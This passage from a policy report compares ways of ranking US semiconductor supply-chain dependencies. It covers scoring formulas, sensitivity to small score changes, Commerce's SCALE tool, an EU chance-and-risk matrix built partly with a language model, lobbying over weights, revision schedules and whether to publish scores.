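| Co-packaged optics | 7 (9) | 7 (11) | 7 (18) | 7 (27) |

The plain product ranks HBM below the power chip, which is hard to defend. It multiplies the two kinds of harm, which lowers HBM's score for having few uses outside AI. But a country that loses both its AI training and its car production suffers the sum of the two losses. The mixed formula therefore adds the kinds of harm, then multiplies the total by the chance of a loss and how long it would last, because duration matters only if the loss happens. It is the best of the four formulas for measuring dependence.

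Lithography moves the most, from first place to sixth. Packaging, the power chip and the optics hardly move, and accelerators stay in the top three. Accelerators score at least as high as HBM in every column, so no weighting can put HBM above them. Gallium has the same advantage over the power chip. An office can find and rank such pairs before it settles the weights.

### How much a point matters

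The gap between HBM at 210 and packaging at 200 is not meaningful, because raising packaging's chance of loss by one point would lift it to 250. Lithography is even more sensitive. If its chance of loss were 2 instead of 1, its expected loss would double to 260 and it would move from sixth place to third. If the scores were added instead, the same change would raise its total by one point and leave its rank unchanged. Multiplication makes the result very sensitive to small changes in low scores, and the chance of a rare event is usually the score analysts know least about.

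A fuller test varies every score at once. If each score could be a point too high or too low, the optics' expected loss could reach 80 at most. Of the other items, only the power chip could fall below that, to 60. The other six ranges overlap so much that even accelerators, at their lowest (252), could fall behind lithography at its highest (300). Such extreme combinations of errors would be rare, so an office could have a computer draw thousands of random sets of scores and count how often each item finished in the top three. It could then publish bands, such as "usually in the top three", instead of exact positions.

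Scores from 1 to 10 also distort differences that analysts can measure. In the earlier comparison of a speciality gas with a logic chip, users lost 2 months of gas supply and 18.5 months of chip supply. An analyst might score them 3 and 7 for time to replace, which makes the chip shortage look a little over twice as bad instead of about nine times as bad. Where an office can measure in real units, such as months, dollars or accelerators, it should multiply those measurements and use scores only for what it cannot measure.

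Estimates in real units are still uncertain. The White House's *2021–2024 Quadrennial Supply Chain Review* (2024) cites a USGS estimate that losing Chinese gallium could cost the United States $3.1 billion, more than twice the $1.4 billion in the later USGS ranking. The larger figure is for a complete halt to China's gallium exports, while the smaller one is for a halt to exports to the United States only. A single "harm" score for gallium would not show which of these events the office had in mind.

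### A different list for each decision

A ranking by expected loss measures dependence, but an office needs more information to decide what to do about any item. The information it needs differs for each decision.

For stockpiling, the example drops items that a government could not cheaply store for years, then ranks the rest by expected loss. For export control, it drops items that score below 5 for how hard China would find them to make or buy, then multiplies each remaining item's score by its total harm. This assumes that losing an item would hurt China about as much as it would hurt the United States. For monitoring, it multiplies total harm by how much the item's position could change within a year.

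| Item | Cheap to store for years? | China's difficulty | Possible change in a year | Stockpile | Control | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | No | 7 | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| HBM | No | 8 | 6 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Advanced packaging | No | 5 | 8 | – | 4 | 1 |
| Immersion lithography | No | 9 | 4 | – | 1 | 3 |
| Gallium | Yes | 1 | 5 | 1 | – | 5 |
| Mature-node power chip | Yes | 1 | 7 | 2 | – | 4 |
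| Co-packaged optics | No | 3 | 9 | – | – | 7 |

Lithography equipment ranks sixth for expected loss but first for export control, and its lead would grow if the formula included ease of enforcement, because few companies sell the equipment. Gallium ranks first for stockpiling, but restricting its export would be useless against China. If the office ranked stockpiles by loss avoided per dollar, the power chip might overtake gallium because it is cheap.

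Packaging comes fourth or fifth in every ranking of dependence but first for monitoring. Intel, Amkor and other companies are competing for the packaging orders TSMC can't fill, so a score from 2025 may already be wrong. Accelerators need less separate attention because an office that monitors HBM and packaging will already know about most threats to their supply. Co-packaged optics ranks last, though a cheap study of it could still be worthwhile.

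### SCALE: 431 industries and more than 40 indicators

The US Commerce Department has built an economy-wide ranking of this kind with its SCALE tool, which Harris (2024) introduced in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Grant T. Harris at Supply Chain Summit*. The tool covers 431 goods-producing industries and groups its indicators into criticality (how important the industry is to the government), vulnerability (how exposed it is to disruption) and resiliency (how easily it could recover). The trade publication MeriTalk reports that there are 41 indicators. Commerce specialists set the weights and the thresholds for a high score. The tool produces a heat map with the riskiest industries in red.

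SCALE measures lasting weaknesses and does not track disruptions as they happen. It also lacks companies' confidential data on their suppliers, according to *Department of Commerce Unveils New Tool to Inform Supply Chain Risk Mitigation* (2024), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. An office could use SCALE to decide where to look but would still need a survey to find a problem like Nexperia's, which depended on which suppliers each carmaker had approved.

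One of the first uses of SCALE was a study of AI data centres. With help from industry, Commerce identified six inputs with especially vulnerable supply chains: backup generators, printed circuit boards, new cooling technologies, cement, networking equipment and semiconductors. A ranking limited to chips would have left out most of these.

The White House review, which published the first general findings in December 2024, found that nearly every industry scored high on at least one indicator of risk. This is expected with so many indicators. If 40 unrelated indicators each flagged one industry in ten, about 98.5 per cent of industries would have at least one flag. The review also found, more usefully, that over 86 per cent of industries depend on inputs from other industries at medium-high or high risk. Chemicals alone are an input to 396 of the 431 industries.

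The White House review compares four categories of semiconductor product and rates bare wafers as the riskiest, because China's share of world wafer exports is growing and the Made in China 2025 plan includes wafers. China's share of American wafer imports rose from about 6 per cent in 2019 to 13 per cent in 2023. But the review also says that the United States does not rely heavily on any single source of wafers, so the rating seems to reflect where the market is heading more than an immediate danger.

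Chipmaking equipment ranks as less risky than wafers because its suppliers are generally diverse. The main concerns are that world supply is concentrated and that most of the equipment enters the country through Los Angeles, where earthquakes and wildfires could close the port. The review calls extreme-ultraviolet lithography a "glaring exception" to the diversity of suppliers. Only one company in the world makes these machines, so an average for the whole category can understate their risk.

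Harris said that Commerce would not publish SCALE's ratings or its "internal mechanics", partly because they include factors related to national security. Outsiders therefore don't know how SCALE weights its criteria, or even whether it adds or multiplies them. He also said that SCALE would have flagged medical protective equipment before the pandemic. Nobody outside the government can check this claim, and the people who built SCALE already knew about that shortage when they built it.

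The Trump administration has kept SCALE. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that runs it, describes the tool as in use in June 2025 in its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) and plans to refine it through 2030. However, the Commerce Secretary abolished the department's advisory committee on supply-chain competitiveness in March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Trade Administration*. Commerce had promised to keep consulting that committee. The U.S. House of Representatives has passed the *Promoting Resilient Supply Chains Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would create a permanent supply-chain programme in the department.

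### Europe's chance-and-risk matrix

The EU's ranking tool for chips comes from ALLPROS, an alliance of semiconductor companies, member states and the European Commission. Its chance-and-risk matrix plots each risk or opportunity by its estimated impact in millions of euros (vertical axis) and the resources needed to deal with it (horizontal axis). Those in the upper right, which have a large impact and need many resources, are candidates for joint European action. That makes sense for problems too big for one company, but a government that wanted the most benefit for its money would start in the upper left, where the impact is large and fewer resources are needed.

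*A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates entries for the matrix automatically. The system used the language model GPT-4o to extract about 167,000 statements of risk or opportunity from public documents by Intel, Infineon, Texas Instruments, the gas supplier Air Liquide and the wafer maker Siltronic. Merging similar statements left 76,207. These "items" are statements such as a warning about trade restrictions, so the system does not rank products. A different language model checked a sample of 500 and rated 76 per cent fully valid and another 17 per cent partly valid.

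The system scores each item with a product:

S = category weight × recency × event factor

The category weight runs from 0.8 for local problems, such as staffing, to 1.4 for those that spread through the supply chain, such as geopolitics. The recency factor is e^(−0.1 × age), where age is the number of years from the latest source document to 2025, so it falls by about 10 per cent a year. The event factor is 1 + 0.3 × ln(1 + E), where E is the total score of the past events linked to the item. Salkić and colleagues used industry research and experts to rate 250 such events, then had the language model refine the ratings.

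For example, a geopolitical risk from a 2024 document scores 1.4 × 0.905 × 1.47, or about 1.9, when it is linked to two rounds of export controls that score 1.97 and 1.90. A staffing risk from the same document with no linked events scores 0.8 × 0.905 × 1, or about 0.7. The formula does not measure how much money the company would lose or how likely the loss is.

The language model then rates each company's top 100 risks and top 100 opportunities from 1 to 10, separately for relevance to chipmaking and to Europe. Two ratings of 10 raise an item's score by half, and two ratings of 1 cut it by 40 per cent. This step moved items by 20 to 33 places on average. One of Infineon's risks, about concentrated manufacturing, rose from 77th to first.

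Salkić and colleagues' main finding is that trade restrictions are the dominant risk across all five companies. That may well be right, but the formula was likely to produce this result because geopolitical risks get the highest category weight and the five highest-scoring events are all recent government actions on trade or chip policy. Salkić and colleagues acknowledge that geopolitical risks rank first partly because of the weights. Setting every category weight to 1 would test whether trade restrictions still rank first.

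The system also does not yet fill in the alliance's matrix. The language model scores impact and urgency from 1 to 10 in the final charts, while the alliance's axes measure euros and resources. An urgent problem can be cheap to fix, so somebody would still have to estimate the costs.

### Why agreement with experts is weak evidence

To check the rankings, one expert per company picked and ordered the ten most important risks and the ten best opportunities. Salkić and colleagues compared these lists with the system's order using Spearman's rank correlation:

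ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's positions on the two lists, and n is the number of items. A ρ of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The average ρ was 0.55 for risks and 0.72 for opportunities. With ten items, this means an item's positions on the two lists typically differed by nearly three places for risks and just over two for opportunities. Results varied widely between companies. For risks, ρ was 0.97 for Infineon but 0.24 for Siltronic.

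The experts chose from the system's top 100 and could see its scores, which probably pulled their rankings towards the system's. They could not add risks that the system had missed. Salkić and colleagues plan to use several experts per company, which would show how far experts agree. If two experts' rankings typically correlated at only 0.6, even a system that captured everything their judgements had in common would typically reach only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) with each of them, so 1 would be the wrong standard for judging it.

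Even perfect agreement would not show that a ranking was accurate, because experts can all make the same mistake. The S&P analyst who wrongly expected carmakers to have time to replace Nexperia's parts, for example, knew the industry well, and a system that copied that analyst's judgement would also have been wrong. A better test would be to save the ranking and check after a year or two whether the risks near the top had caused more harm than those further down. Serious disruptions are rare, so this test would need many items and several years.

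### Counting the same weakness twice

A ranking can count the same fact more than once under different names. The White House review's framework includes exposure to foreign coercion under criticality, and imports from "countries of concern" under trade concentration. A product that comes mostly from China would score badly on both. Such overlaps give China extra weight that no one deliberately chose.

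Adding a column for market concentration to the seven items would have a similar effect. Concentrated items are often slow to replace, so the new column would partly repeat the one for replacement time and raise lithography's total again. An office can test for this by removing one criterion at a time and ranking the items again. If the ranking hardly changes, the removed criterion either matters little or repeats another. The office should then check whether the two criteria measure different things, as they do when an item has one supplier but many ready substitutes.

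Items can overlap, just as criteria can. Accelerators, HBM and packaging are all parts of one supply chain, so three entries near the top of the ranking may reflect a single problem. This matters most when an office spends money. If HBM supply is what limits accelerator output, subsidising packaging as well as HBM may add few accelerators. The office should therefore choose its first item, rescore the others as if that problem were solved, and then choose the next.

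### Lobbying over weights

Companies have a stake in how the criteria are weighted. A lithography company would want a high weight on time to replace, while a gallium refiner would prefer one on the chance of loss. Industry already tries to influence these tools. The Consumer Brands Association's *How Commerce's SCALE Tool Takes Another Step Toward Keeping Supply Chains* says that the association has worked with Commerce to guide the development of tools like SCALE. Commerce had invited such help in *General Methodology Questions for Supply Chain Risk Assessment*, which asked the public which definitions, indicators and data it should use. Excluding companies would make the scores worse, because they know things about supply chains that officials need to learn.

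Lobbying over weights can affect the ranking less than one might expect. In the example, only accelerators, lithography and gallium can come first outright in a weighted sum, whatever the weights. For HBM, the power chip and the optics, there is always another item that scores at least as high on every criterion. Packaging scores higher than accelerators only on harm to other products, and a weight large enough to put packaging ahead of accelerators would raise lithography's total far more. A packaging company would do better to lobby over packaging's scores, or to persuade officials to list packaging under a narrower heading.

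An office can set the weights before anyone sees the scores, which makes it harder to choose weights that favor particular items. To set them, it could ask senior officials concrete questions, such as whether they would rather prevent a six-month halt in AI training or in car production. If the Commerce and Defense Departments answer differently, the office should calculate the ranking with each department's weights and show ministers which items move. It should not average the answers, because that would hide a disagreement that only ministers can settle.

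### When to revise

Items need different review schedules because some change faster than others. High-bandwidth memory replaced packaging as the main limit on accelerator supply within a year, while gallium has been on official lists since 2011. An office could review fast-moving items every quarter and the rest once a year, with an immediate review after an event such as a new export ban. It should change the weights much less often, perhaps every four years, because frequent changes would invite constant lobbying and make it hard to tell whether an item's rank changed because of new conditions or new weights.

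Frequent revision takes a lot of staff time. If each score takes two days of work, rescoring 100 items on four criteria takes 800 working days, or nearly four analysts for a year. The office can save much of that time by updating only the scores that could change a decision. If gallium would stay first for stockpiling whether its chance of loss was scored 6 or 9, the office doesn't need to determine which score is right.

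Items near a threshold can also go on and off a list for trivial reasons, as helium did in the EU. The EU could have prevented this by removing a material only if its economic importance fell well below the 2.8 threshold, say to under 2.5. Companies plan investments over many years, so a stable list is worth a small loss of accuracy.

### Publishing the method but not the scores

Governments have good reasons to keep the scores secret. A list of the items whose loss would most harm the United States would help a rival choose what to cut off. Some scores also depend on information that companies gave in confidence, such as how much inventory they hold or which suppliers they have approved. Companies would share less if they expected it to be published.

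Those reasons mostly do not apply to the method. An office could publish its criteria, formula, weights and data sources without revealing how any sensitive item scored, and outsiders could then find mistakes. The White House review probably contains one. Its footnote on gallium and germanium, which are metals, says that SCALE covers "these gases" under a customs code for rare gases. The footnote then gives import figures for that code and says that SCALE flags no high risk there apart from dependence on adversaries. The mistake may be only in the footnote, or SCALE may be tracking the wrong product for two of the materials China has restricted. Nobody outside the government can tell which, but a trade specialist could settle the question in minutes if Commerce published the list of codes SCALE uses.

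A rival could use a published method and public data to reconstruct some of the scores. But China already knows that it produces nearly all the world's gallium, so hiding a score based on that fact protects very little. A rival would still lack the private data, which contains the valuable secrets. Companies might also learn from the method which answers would raise their scores. Officials can reduce that risk by comparing companies' answers with those of their customers, who have less to gain from exaggerating.

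The official mineral rankings are more open because the EU and the USGS publish their scores as well as their methods. Outsiders could therefore see how far gallium would have fallen if the USGS had assigned a lower probability to China cutting off supply. For chips, an office could publish worked examples for a few non-sensitive items and let reviewers with security clearance from another department recalculate the rest. It could also release the full scores after about five years, when most would be of little use to a rival but outsiders could still check them against what had happened.
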